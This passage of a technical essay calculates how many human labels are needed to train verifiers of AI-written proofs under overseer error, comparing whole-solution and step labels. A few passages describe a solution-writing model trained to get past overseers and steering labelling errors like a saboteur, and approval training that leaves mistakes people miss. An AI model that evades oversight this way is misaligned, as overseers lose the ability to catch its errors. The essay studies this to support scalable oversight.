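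Repeated labels can also be used to estimate how often overseers err. Two overseers who err independently at rate η disagree about accepting or rejecting a solution with probability 2η(1 − η), so disagreement on 18 percent of solutions gives an estimate of η = 0.1. If they make the same mistakes, they disagree less often and the estimate is too low.

### Missed faults and false alarms

So far, the noise rate has been the same for correct and faulty solutions. But overseers may well miss faults more often than they invent them, since noticing a fault takes active effort and accepting a plausible step doesn't. For accept-or-reject labels, let α be the probability that an overseer rejects a correct solution and β the probability that an overseer accepts a faulty one. The target ε now counts only wrong verdicts, not errors in locating the fault.

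Suppose α = 0.02 and β = 0.3. A developer who simply counts disagreements has to plan for the larger rate, which means 166,800 labels. One who knows both rates can do much better by choosing the verifier that makes the recorded labels most probable. Under this rule, disagreeing with a "reject" costs a verifier three times as much as disagreeing with an "accept", because overseers seldom reject a correct solution. The derivation goes through as before with

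g(α, β) = 1 − √((1 − α)β) − √(α(1 − β))

in place of g(η). This is 0.34 here and brings the count down to 41,000.

Weighting matters even more if overseers miss most faults. With β = 0.6, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with more labels than h* does, so counting disagreements picks the wrong verifier no matter how many labels there are. The weighted rule still works and needs about 96,900 labels. It works whenever α + β is below 1, which means overseers are more likely to reject a faulty solution than a correct one. But the developer needs good estimates of both rates, and β has to be the same for every faulty solution, which is rarely true when some faults are subtle and others are obvious.

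### Mistakes on hard steps

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes Massart noise, a model in which each item x has its own error rate η(x). One reason it gives for the model is that human experts may find some items harder to label than others. If η(x) is at most some η below one half for every solution, the formula still holds with that maximum. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) gives a rate for finite classes of order ln(|H|/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)). This rate looks better because its ε measures extra disagreement with the noisy labels rather than the verifier's true error. A verifier that errs on 5 percent of solutions may show only 5(1 − 2η) percentage points of extra disagreement, so restating the rate in terms of true error brings back the factor (1 − 2η)².

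Budgeting from the average error rate can give far too few labels. Suppose overseers mislabel 2 percent of easy solutions and 45 percent of hard ones, and one solution in ten is hard. The average error rate is 6.3 percent, for which the formula gives 27,100 labels. But a verifier that is wrong about just over half of the hard solutions and right about the rest misses the 5 percent target, and only labels with a 45 percent error rate can show this. With η = 0.45, the formula gives 2.8 million labels. Majority votes don't help much, because the majority of nine independent overseers with this error rate is still wrong 38 percent of the time. It is probably better to give the hard solutions to more skilled overseers, or to allow more time for them.

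Once η(x) exceeds one half for some solutions, buying more labels no longer solves the problem. In an example from Angluin and Laird, 10 percent of items are of kind a and get a wrong label 60 percent of the time. The other 90 percent are of kind b and get a wrong label 48 percent of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels. A rule that is wrong about every a and right about every b disagrees with 47.2 percent, so training chooses it. Adding labels makes that choice more certain, even though most labels are correct.

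### Mistakes that overseers share

An overseer in a hurry might check step 4 of the proof about 24 only for n = 3, 5 and 7, which don't reveal its error. Other overseers may well try the same numbers and make the same mistake. If 60 percent of overseers accept the step, a majority vote among three will accept it 65 percent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 will accept it 98 percent of the time.

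The verifier learns to reproduce overseers' labels, including mistakes that most overseers share, and these mistakes set a minimum for its error rate. Suppose overseers always accept one kind of faulty solution that makes up 3 percent of all solutions, and a verifier in H does the same. Training then leads towards that verifier. Because ε allows an error rate of 5 percent, only 2 percentage points remain for all other mistakes, which raises the number of labels needed from 13,900 to 34,800 even if the labels contain no other errors. If this kind of solution makes up 5 percent or more of the total, no number of labels will reach the target.

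*Computational Complexity Theory*, another research agenda from the AI Security Institute, treats such shared mistakes as the normal case, describing the biases of human judges as "highly correlated across time and across different judges". It lists as an open problem how a debate between AI systems could avoid questions that exploit these biases.

The floor can also rise over time. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper on plans to have AI systems do AI safety research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to win human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch, even if the model has no intention to deceive. They also expect models to make mistakes unlike human ones, and people may overlook even easily corrected ones. If they are right, the overseers' error rate measured on one model's solutions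 is too low for a later model trained on their verdicts.

It is less clear how far this applies to mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, meaning that experts reliably agree about what is correct. They are mainly concerned with tasks such as judging what an experiment implies, where there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. But experts may agree on a proof only after long study, and the overseers who label thousands of solutions have less time for each.

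### Errors that an adversary chooses

In the worst case, an adversary places the errors where they do the most damage. Kearns and Li analyse this case, called the malicious model, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each training example has probability η of coming from the adversary, who knows the correct verifier and the state of the training procedure and may supply any solution with any label. They prove that no training method can guarantee an error rate of ε unless η is below ε/(1 + ε), regardless of how many labels there are or how much computing power the learner has. For ε = 0.05, the limit on η is 4.76 percent.

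A simplified version of the argument uses two verifiers that disagree only on one kind of solution, which makes up 5 percent of the total. Suppose the adversary controls a fraction η = 4.76 percent of 10,000 examples. About 9,524 examples are then genuine, and 476 of those are correctly labeled solutions of the disputed kind. The adversary uses its 476 examples to add solutions of the same kind with the opposite label. The learner receives equal numbers of both labels for these solutions, so it cannot tell which verifier is correct, and whichever it picks may be wrong on 5 percent of all solutions.

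The number of labels needed becomes very large as η approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that at least on the order of d/Δ + ε/Δ² examples are necessary, where Δ is the distance between η and the limit.

In most labelling projects the developer draws the solutions, so an adversary can tamper only with the labels. This doesn't make the problem easier if the adversary can see the whole sample before choosing which labels to change. For that case, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives 2η as the best error rate that any verifier with fixed yes-or-no verdicts can guarantee. In the example, the adversary can produce the same tie by flipping only half of the labels on the disputed kind of solution, or 2.5 percent of all labels. If 2.5 percent of labels were wrong at random instead, the developer could make up for them by increasing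 the sample from 13,900 to 20,200.

Blanc also shows that a verifier that accepts each solution with some probability can lower the guarantee to η plus an excess that shrinks with more labels. It can accept the disputed kind of solution half of the time and be wrong on half of them instead of all. Verifiers with fixed verdicts can do nearly as well when no single example makes up a noticeable share of the data, which is plausible for long written solutions. But the number of labels that Blanc's method needs grows with one over the fourth power of the excess. For an excess of 0.05, this factor is 160,000, which is then multiplied by the VC dimension.

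The malicious error model assumes a saboteur who knows the correct verifier, which few labelling projects have. It is still informative because a solution-writing model trained to get past overseers can push labelling errors where a saboteur would, towards the solutions where wrong labels do the most harm. Assuming that mistakes are independent is therefore optimistic, and becomes less safe the longer such training goes on.

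### Verifiers that are more accurate than their labels

A verifier does not always learn the overseers' shared mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones. The small models stood in for people who label work they cannot fully judge. The large models were consistently more accurate than the labels they learned from. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an extra training term that favoured confident answers even where they contradicted the labels.

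One explanation is based on description length. The large model may already represent the correct rule well, so selecting that rule takes little extra information, while the small model's mistakes follow no pattern that is easy to describe using the large model. For the large model, the mistakes then act like independent noise, which averages out with enough labels.

Suppose overseers wrongly accept a kind of faulty solution that makes up 6 percent of the total. A learner chooses the verifier that minimises the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its disagreements with the accept-or-reject labels. Keeping h* then requires about 0.33 bits of correction per label. If describing the overseers' mistake takes 200 extra bits, the learner adopts the mistake after about 600 labels. If it takes 20,000 bits, the learner keeps h* up to about 61,000 labels. In both cases, additional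 labels eventually make the verifier worse. Burns and colleagues similarly found that large models began to copy the labellers' errors as training went on and would have done better if training had stopped earlier. But choosing when to stop requires some correct labels.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur makes a related point for models that predict numbers. Under the paper's assumptions, the large model improves on the labeller by at least the amount of its misfit to the labels, and a model that reproduces the labels perfectly doesn't improve on the labeller at all.

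This may not work for verifiers trained on human labels. Burns and colleagues got much weaker results with reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, than with language tasks, and reward models are more like verifiers. For reward models, plain training closed only about a tenth of the gap between the labeller and a large model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because pretraining text is full of human reasoning. In the terms above, the overseers' mistake may take 200 bits rather than 20,000. Bowkis and colleagues add that anyone who relies on this kind of generalisation has to predict it, because people cannot directly check that it happened on work they cannot judge.

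### How often people err when they check reasoning

The budget depends heavily on η, and there is some evidence about its size. The labels closest to those in the running example come from *ProcessBench* (2024) by Zheng and colleagues, in which experts read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and marked the first faulty step. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three had given the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30 percent of the total.

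If all experts were equally accurate, erred independently, and never gave the same wrong answer, a discard rate of 30 percent would mean that each expert is right only 61 percent of the time. The true figure for an ordinary solution is probably higher, since disagreements tend to collect on hard or unclear solutions. The number of labelled solutions needed here depends more on how much the mistakes coincide than on how many there are. With η = 0.39, the formula gives 568,000 if every wrong label favours the same rival verifier, but only 33,800 if wrong labels spread evenly over the 20 other positions.

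Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it leaves solutions that are easier to judge than those the verifier will be used on. A PAC guarantee based on this sample therefore doesn't cover hard solutions.

More time and expertise do not remove the errors either. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for testing AI systems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags appeared valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. In the most difficult tier, 19 of 50 problems were affected.

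The 42 percent is an error rate for whole problems, not for step labels. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and one mistake anywhere in the problem or its answer makes the whole problem faulty. If each problem involved 20 independent judgements, an error rate of 2.7 percent per judgement would produce the same total. The figure still shows that expert vetting can leave many errors in place, even in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on an error once somebody has pointed it out. An AI-assisted review flagged errors that the original vetting had missed, and people then only had to check the flags, which suggests that models could help with labelling.

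## Labelling whole solutions or single steps

The counts so far are of labelled solutions. An overseer can give each solution a single accept-or-reject label or label every step. Labelling every step takes more work per solution, so it reduces the total work only if it lowers the number of solutions enough to offset the extra work on each one.

### What step labels leave unchanged

Training picks a verifier from the same class H whether the overseer labels whole solutions or single steps, so ln|H| is the same in both cases (693 in the running example).

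With whole-solution labels the target changes slightly, because ε counts only wrong accept-or-reject verdicts, not misplaced faults. The elimination argument works for both targets, and gives 13,900 labelled solutions for each when every label is correct. Labelling all 20 steps of each solution takes 278,000 judgements.

Let c be the time an overseer needs to judge a whole solution, measured in step judgements. An overseer who checks every line has c = 20 and also needs time for 278,000 step judgements in total. One who skims for the weak point might have c = 5 and need time for 69,600, if skimming produced correct labels.

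The overseer with c = 20 has already judged each step, so they lose almost nothing by writing those verdicts down. With step labels, the guarantee also covers where the fault is. A verifier trained on whole-solution labels may reject the proof about 24 at step 2 and still meet its target. This is harmless if people use only the final verdict, but not if someone tries to repair the proof at the rejected step.

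### What the step verdicts add

The formula allows for the worst case, in which a bad verifier disagrees with the labels on barely 5 percent of solutions. Step labels can expose it more often. For example, if a verifier wrongly objects to step 3 of the proof about 24, the first-error label "4" rules it out, but the label "reject" doesn't, because the verifier also rejects the proof.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this effect. They study functions that reach an answer through intermediate results, which they call the chain of thought, or CoT. For a verifier, the answer is "accept" or "reject" and the intermediate results are the verdicts on the steps. In these terms, their definition and bound are:

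- I(h*, h) = −ln Pr[h and h* give the same verdict on the solution and on each of its steps].
- I(ε) = the smallest I(h*, h) among all verifiers h in H whose accept-or-reject verdict is wrong on more than a share ε of solutions.
- m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε).

The proof uses the same elimination argument, but the highest chance that a bad verifier agrees with all the labels on one solution is now e^(−I(ε)) instead of 1 − ε. If the step labels add nothing, I(0.05) is about −ln 0.95 = 0.051, and the number of solutions needed is nearly the same as before. Altabaa and colleagues prove that I(ε) is never below ε, so correct step labels never raise this bound on the number of solutions. They also prove that with fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) solutions, there is a chance of at least δ that some bad verifier still agrees with every label.

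They tested the prediction on two small classes of functions. The first was finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The learner saw either only the final yes or no, or both that answer and the whole sequence of states. For strings of 10 symbols, the theory predicted that seeing the states would cut the number of examples needed for zero error by a factor of about 600, and the simulations gave a factor between 100 and 1,000. In the second class, each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, for 16 steps. The predicted factor was about 6, and the observed factor was about 5.

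Verifiers probably gain less, because a sequence of states is much more informative than a sequence of yeses. If h* and a rival verifier both accept a solution, both have accepted every step, so step labels cannot distinguish them there. Step labels add information only on solutions that both reject, all of which are faulty. If 5 percent of solutions are faulty, a rival with a verdict error of 5 percent can differ from h* at some step on at most 10 percent of solutions. Step labels can then reduce the number of solutions needed from 13,900 to 6,600 at best. If half of the solutions are faulty, the limit is 55 percent and the lowest possible count is about 870. Reaching either limit would require every rival to misplace the fault in every faulty solution.

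Because I(ε) is a minimum, a single rival can also cancel the gain. Suppose H contains a verifier that is perfect except that it accepts inferences like step 4 of the proof about 24, and suppose such an inference is the only fault in just over 5 percent of solutions. The verifier also gets the final verdict wrong on those solutions, but it agrees with h* on every step of all the others. I(0.05) then returns to about 0.051.

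Separating the rivals by how hard they are to catch can lower the estimate, because only a small share of them may be this hard. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ rivals have a single blind spot like this one, and step labels expose all the others on at least 20 percent of solutions. Applying the same union bound to each group separately gives 3,120 solutions, or 62,400 step judgements instead of 278,000. Whole-solution labels would still need up to 13,900 solutions. Nobody knows how a real verifier's rivals divide between these two groups.

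Step labels can do harm if no verifier in H can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues give an example of a class that can match every final answer but none of the chains. A learner that tries to fit both then has no guarantee, and would do better to ignore the chains. Labels on steps after a fault could cause the same problem. If overseers have no convention for labelling step 5 of the proof about 24, no verifier can match their step labels, even if one matches all their accept-or-reject labels. Labelling only the first error in each solution avoids this problem.

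### One rule for every step

The number of steps, T, can also affect the size of the class. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Malach analysed chains in which each position has its own rule. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, point out that the number of examples needed must then grow in proportion to T. They instead use one rule for all positions, just as a language model uses the same weights for every word it writes. If the learner sees the chains, the number of examples needed grows only with d log T, where d is the VC dimension of the rule.

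In the running example, separate 1,000-bit verifiers for the 20 steps would take 20,000 bits in total to describe, and the formula would give 277,000 labelled solutions. A single 1,000-bit verifier for all steps needs 13,900.

Joshi and colleagues also prove that when the learner sees only final answers, even a shared rule can require a number of examples proportional to T. For some classes, fewer than dT/2 examples leave an error rate of at least 25 percent with a probability of at least 80 percent. These results concern models that write a chain, so they don't directly support using step labels to train a verifier. A model learning to write a chain from final answers alone doesn't see the intermediate text, which would differ for each candidate rule. A verifier trained on whole-solution labels still sees that text and lacks only the overseer's verdicts on the steps.

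Every verifier in H evaluates the same inputs, and its outputs on them determine which solutions it accepts, so Sauer's lemma also limits the number of accept-or-reject patterns. The number of solutions needed with whole-solution labels therefore grows with d log T, as it does with first-error labels in the theorem of Balcan and colleagues.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) later removed the logarithm by proving that learners that see the chain need a number of examples that doesn't depend on T, although the bound includes another quantity that can be exponentially larger than d. The paper also shows that when learners see only final answers, the number of examples can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear.

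Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the best possible rate for binary outputs, (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant, by training several predictors on random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote at each step. For T = 20 and δ = 0.05, the method needs ten predictors. They also cite a proof that a single predictor that fits all the data can still need the factor log T. Voting helps because a different minority of the predictors may err at each step, so the majority can be right throughout even when no single predictor is. Their theorem covers models that write chains, but the same reasoning seems to apply to verifiers.

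### The case for labelling only outcomes

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that outcome labels are statistically no worse than step labels, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. In their reinforcement learning setting, each step has a reward, and the outcome label is the exact sum of the rewards in one solution. The learner looks for a function that scores single steps so that each solution's scores add up to its recorded total.

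Errors on individual steps can cancel in a solution's total, for instance when the learned function scores step 3 too high and step 9 too low. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same intermediate state. If the summed error before that state varied a lot between solutions, the errors after it could not cancel it in every case, and some totals would be wrong. So if the errors in the totals are small, the summed errors before and after each commonly visited state must be nearly constant across solutions.

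The theorem limits the error in the estimated average reward of a new model to the order of

T^(3/2) × √(C ln(|R|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of labelled solutions and R is the set of candidate reward functions. C is the largest factor by which any step, in any state, is more common in the new model's solutions than in the labelled ones. Solving for n gives a number of the order of T³C ln(|R|/δ)/ε². With 20 steps, T³ is 8,000, which is large but far from exponential. The result assumes that R is finite and contains the true reward function, that the labelled solutions are independent draws from one model, and that C is not too large.

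Two of these conditions fit verifiers badly. First, a "reject" label is not a sum of step scores. From a total of 19 out of 20, the learner could infer that exactly one step is faulty, while "reject" is compatible with any number of faults. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a process of 100 steps, each correct 99 percent of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37 percent of the time.

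Second, C can be very large for written reasoning. An overseer judges a step given everything before it, so the state is the whole text so far, and two solutions rarely share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for language models that write word by word, C then depends on ratios between the probabilities of whole texts. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each step of a 20-step solution, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. Emadi argues that, for this reason, the theorem does not cover long reasoning chains.

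When new solutions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, C is 1 and this difficulty disappears. Both kinds of label then require similar numbers of solutions, which agrees with the elimination argument's figure of 13,900 for each. The difficulty returns when the model writing the solutions changes.

The equivalence also has a limit. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step problems in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. The exponent is the number of parameters in the reward function, so the gap can be large even when solutions are short. In these problems the learner must find good actions by trial and error, whereas a developer who trains a verifier starts with a sample of solutions.

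Emadi derives a different kind of limit for learners that see only whether the final answer is correct. The information this gives about an early step shrinks by a constant factor with each later step, until almost none is left. In an example from chip manufacturing, with a factor of 0.85 per stage and 10,000 tested items, outcomes are informative about roughly the last 47 stages. A 20-step solution with the same factor would be well within that range. The loss is also smaller when an overseer reads the whole solution and rejects it for any fault, because an error in step 1 then counts even if the final answer is right.

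### Errors that add up over the steps

All these results assume correct labels or exact rewards. Human error can make whole-solution labels much less reliable, because each one depends on many judgements.

Suppose an overseer misjudges each step with probability η = 0.05, independently of the others, and rejects a solution if any step looks faulty. A correct 20-step solution passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. A solution with one faulty step passes only if the overseer misses the fault and judges the other 19 steps correctly, which happens 1.9 percent of the time.

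Training by counting disagreements with these labels fails because the overseer rejects most correct solutions. The rule that weights missed faults and false alarms still works. With α = 0.64 and β = 0.019, g(α, β) is 0.124, and the rule needs about 112,000 solutions, or 2.24 million step judgements.

If the overseer instead records all 20 verdicts, 24,700 solutions are enough, or 494,000 judgements. This count assumes that the overseer labels steps after a fault by a fixed convention, which h* also follows. When a rival differs from h* on a solution, it differs on at least one step, and the label on that step is 95 percent reliable however many other steps there are. The overseer reads every step either way, but discarding the step verdicts multiplies the work by 4.5. The factor is 24 for solutions of 50 steps and about 320 for 100 steps.

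The overseer's mistakes also affect first-error labels. To place a first fault at step k, the overseer must correctly judge the k − 1 valid steps before it and the fault itself, which has probability (1 − η)^k. This probability is 81 percent for the fault in step 4 of the proof about 24, and 36 percent for a fault in step 20. A false alarm also ends the reading, so the overseer may never reach the step on which two verifiers differ.

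Stopping early saves time, however, because the overseer judges only 12.8 steps on average in a correct 20-step solution. If most solutions are correct, the disputed steps are spread evenly over the 20 positions, and training compares verifiers only on the steps the overseer judged, this saving offsets the need for more solutions. The developer then needs 38,500 solutions but still 494,000 judgements. If every dispute is about the last step, the total rises to 839,000 judgements.

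Most overseers would check a doubtful step again before rejecting a solution. Suppose they reject it only if a second look confirms the fault. If the two looks are independent, 95 percent of correct solutions now pass, as do 9 percent of solutions with one fault. Whole-solution labels then need 28,300 solutions and about 594,000 judgements instead of 2.24 million. A second look by the same person is rarely independent, so the real saving is smaller. Because the noise rate of whole-solution labels depends on how people work, a developer has to measure it separately instead of calculating it from the step error rate.

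### A break-even rule

When whole-solution and single-step labels have separate noise rates, a simple comparison is enough to choose between them. The rule below is a new calculation based on the noise formula.

1. Let M = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε, the number of solutions needed when every label is correct.
2. Whole-solution labels need M/g(η_whole) solutions, each of which costs c step judgements.
3. Step labels need M/g(η_step) solutions, each of which costs T judgements.
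4. M appears in both totals and cancels, so step labels are cheaper when c/g(η_whole) is greater than T/g(η_step).

The verifier's description length and the targets ε and δ therefore change the number of judgements needed but don't affect the choice between whole-solution and step labels. With T = 20 and η_step = 0.05, T/g(η_step) is 35.5 and step labels require 494,000 judgements. The table gives the number required for whole-solution labels for comparison.

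| Noise rate of whole-solution labels | Judgements at c = 5 | Judgements at c = 20 | Step labels are cheaper when c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 123,000 | 494,000 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 174,000 | 696,000 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 348,000 | 1.4 million | 7.1 |
| 0.3 | 834,000 | 3.3 million | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 million | 13.8 million | 0.7 |

An overseer who reads every line and still gets 10 percent of verdicts wrong should record a verdict for each step. If the overseer can judge a whole solution with the same accuracy in a quarter of that time, whole-solution labels are better because they take about a third as much time in total. At a noise rate of 0.3, step labels take less total time even if judging a whole solution takes only as long as judging four steps.

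A case with a single rival gives a check on the rule. Suppose the rival differs from h* on 5 percent of solutions, and the developer wants at most a 1 percent chance that it does as well as h*. By direct calculation, the developer needs about 120 solutions at η = 0.05, 160 at η = 0.1 and 700 at η = 0.3. The last two numbers are 1.3 and 5.8 times the first, while the rule predicts 1.4 and 6.8, so the rule is slightly too favourable to step labels here. Its ratios become more accurate as the permitted chance shrinks, and with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rivals the permitted chance for each must be extremely small.

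When people skim and miss many faults, the rule can use g(α, β). At the earlier example's rates of 2 percent false alarms and 60 percent missed faults, whole-solution labels need 96,900 solutions. At c = 5, that is about 484,000 judgements, almost the same as for step labels. Skimming can therefore be worthwhile even when it misses most faults, but only if every fault is equally easy to miss.

The rule leaves out any extra information in the step verdicts, which would lower the cost of step labels further. It also leaves out the cost of obtaining solutions. At η_whole = 0.1, whole-solution labels need 34,800 solutions and step labels need 24,700, so a high cost per solution is a reason to label steps even when c is below 14. The rule also treats T and η_step as fixed, although writing a solution in smaller steps changes both.

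### When mistakes on steps are not independent

The figure of 36 percent assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over solutions. Suppose instead that an overseer labels nine solutions out of ten without a mistake, but is so tired for the tenth that half of its step labels are wrong. The noise rate per step is still 5 percent, but 90 percent of correct solutions now pass, and faulty ones almost never do. Accept-or-reject labels then need only 20,400 solutions and 407,000 judgements, fewer than the 494,000 that the formula gives for step labels. Step labels cannot actually need more than 407,000, since a learner could always reduce them to accept-or-reject labels, but in this case they have little or no advantage. Labelling steps therefore helps less when the same number of wrong labels is concentrated in a few solutions than when it is spread over many.

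A low average error rate on steps can also hide many missed faults. If 1 percent of steps are faulty, and overseers miss 60 percent of these but wrongly object to only 1 percent of valid steps, they mislabel 1.6 percent of steps. Using that average as η_step gives a requirement of 371,000 judgements. Using the two rates separately gives 1.7 million, because the verifier has to learn about faults from faulty steps that are usually mislabelled. A developer can estimate how often overseers miss faults by putting known faults into some solutions and counting how many they find.

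Labelling steps doesn't remove mistakes that overseers share. Suppose they always object to one valid kind of inference, which makes up 2 percent of steps. If these steps are spread at random, 33 percent of 20-step solutions contain at least one. Overseers who label whole solutions will reject all of those, even the correct ones. A verifier that learns the step labels perfectly will also reject them, so its error rate on solutions is just as high. Step labels make such a mistake easier to find, because an expert who reviews a sample of the rejected steps will keep seeing the same kind of inference.

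## Choosing how small the steps should be

The break-even rule treats the number of steps and the error rate per step as fixed. A developer can change both by asking the model to write out more of its reasoning or by using a program to split the steps into smaller ones.

Step 4 of the proof about 24 shows how this can help. It can be split into "any number that is a multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 4 × 6" and "4 × 6 = 24". The first piece relies on the rule that a multiple of two numbers is also a multiple of their product. A small example shows that this rule is false, since 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 6 but not of 12. An overseer who has only this piece to check is more likely to notice the error than one who tests the final claim on n = 3, 5 and 7. Each judgement also takes less time, and a verifier for small steps may need only a shorter rule. But there are more judgements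 to make, the overseer has to recall the earlier steps each time, and a step can be split incorrectly.

### Twenty, thirty or sixty steps

Suppose an overseer takes 3 units of time to judge each of 20 steps and gets 15 percent of them wrong. If each step is cut into thirds, the overseer judges 60 steps, takes 1 unit for each, and gets 5 percent wrong. Judging the whole solution takes 60 units either way. As in the break-even rule, the quantity to compare is the time per solution divided by g(η), which is about 210 for the large steps and 106 for the small ones. Multiplying by the 13,900 solutions of the running example gives totals of 2.9 million and 1.5 million units of time, respectively.

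The overseer doesn't have to be more careful to get this gain, most of which comes from recording three verdicts instead of one. Someone who misjudges 5 percent of single inferences makes at least one mistake in 14 percent of groups of three, close to the 15 percent assumed for large steps.

Now suppose that half of the 3 units goes into recalling what the earlier steps established, and that this takes as long for a small step. A small step then takes 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 units, and the gain disappears. The table adds a middle option with 30 steps and an error rate of 10 percent, roughly the combined rate for two inferences at 5 percent each.

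| Steps per solution | η | Time divided by g(η), no recall needed | Time divided by g(η), 1.5 units of recall per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 210 | 210 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 150 | 188 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 106 | 213 |

With recall included, 30 steps are better than 20 or 60. The best step size depends on how long recall takes and how quickly errors build up within a step. A developer can estimate both by having overseers judge a few dozen solutions cut in two or three ways and comparing their labels with those of an expert who had plenty of time.

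Mistakes in dividing a solution into small steps add to the noise. If 3 percent of the steps misstate the original, so that a correct verdict on the step is wrong for the solution, η rises to about 0.08 and the figure of 106 rises to 131. This assumes the misstatements are random. A program that always drops the same kind of assumption causes a systematic error, which more labels don't remove. *FaithSieve* (2026), which checks pieces of proofs in Lean, lists ways the formal version of a piece can differ from the original, such as omitting an assumption, reversing an implication, or replacing the claim with a different one that happens to be provable.

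### When small steps need a shorter rule

A verifier for small steps has to recognise only elementary inferences, while one for large steps also has to recognise combinations of them. If using small steps shortens the description of the verifier's rule from 1,000 to 600 bits, the number of solutions needed with correct labels drops from 13,900 to 8,400. With η = 0.05, the shorter rule needs 14,900 solutions. Even at 2 units of time per small step, labelling them takes 1.8 million units, compared with 2.9 million for the large steps, so a shorter rule can make up for the time spent on recall.

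The 600 bits are an assumption, and the actual reduction may be smaller. A pretrained model may already recognise the common combinations, in which case cutting them up saves few bits. If the developer used the labels to choose the cutting program, the bits needed to describe that program count too, and a 400-bit description would cancel the reduction.

The finished verifier also has more chances to err. If its errors are independent, it can misjudge only about one step in 1,170 and still accept 95 percent of correct 60-step solutions, compared with one in 390 for 20-step solutions. The count of 8,400 solutions already allows for this. In the VC version, the factor log T rises by 37 percent.

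### Parity: easier training without fewer labels

The best theoretical case for splitting reasoning into smaller steps comes from a puzzle called parity. Someone secretly picks half of the positions in a string of d zeros and ones. For each training string, the learner is told whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, and it must learn to predict this for new strings. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient descent gets almost no useful signal from parity, because even a guess with all but one of the positions right gives the correct answer for exactly half of all strings, which is no better than chance.

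Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, added labels for intermediate results, starting with the parity of each pair of secret positions, then of each group of four, and so on up to the full set. They proved that a simple network can then learn the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d. Without these labels, its error rate stays near one half unless the number of updates is exponential in d. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 32-bit strings. It learned the task easily with the intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates.

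Their most general result is that, with enough intermediate labels, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently by any method from final answers alone.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it receives the correct earlier results while learning each new one. The paper also reports experiments with 100,000 strings of 64 bits, where the task was to find the parity of the bits at 32 secret positions. A network trained only on final answers never did better than guessing, while one that received the correct intermediate results solved the task. A third network had to build on its own intermediate results, and its errors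 accumulated until it failed. It succeeded once a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

The network trained on final answers had more than enough labels. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to pick 32 positions out of 64, so the description length is 61 bits. Every wrong choice gives the wrong label for half of all strings, so by the elimination argument, 65 labelled strings are enough to rule out all the wrong choices with 95 percent confidence. Kim and Suzuki note that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the answer from a number of strings proportional to d, in about d³ operations.

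Intermediate labels can even raise the total number of labels needed. By the same elimination argument, 20 strings are enough to identify all 16 pairs of secret positions, but each string then needs 16 labels, for a total of 320 instead of 65. Splitting the task still reduces the computation needed for training.

The negative results also have limits. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result for parity covers only full gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset for every update. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity efficiently from a specially constructed starting point. Wies and colleagues also needed a number of intermediate labels proportional to d, and they leave open whether a few would be enough.

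Unlike these learners, a verifier reads steps that a model has already written. If a solution only states that the secret positions contain an odd number of ones, the verifier has to solve the full parity problem, but if the solution writes out the sums pair by pair, each check is trivial once the verifier knows the pairs. Smaller steps may therefore make it possible to train a verifier where a larger step would leave out a long calculation, even if they don't reduce the number of labels needed.

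### When people judged only the pieces

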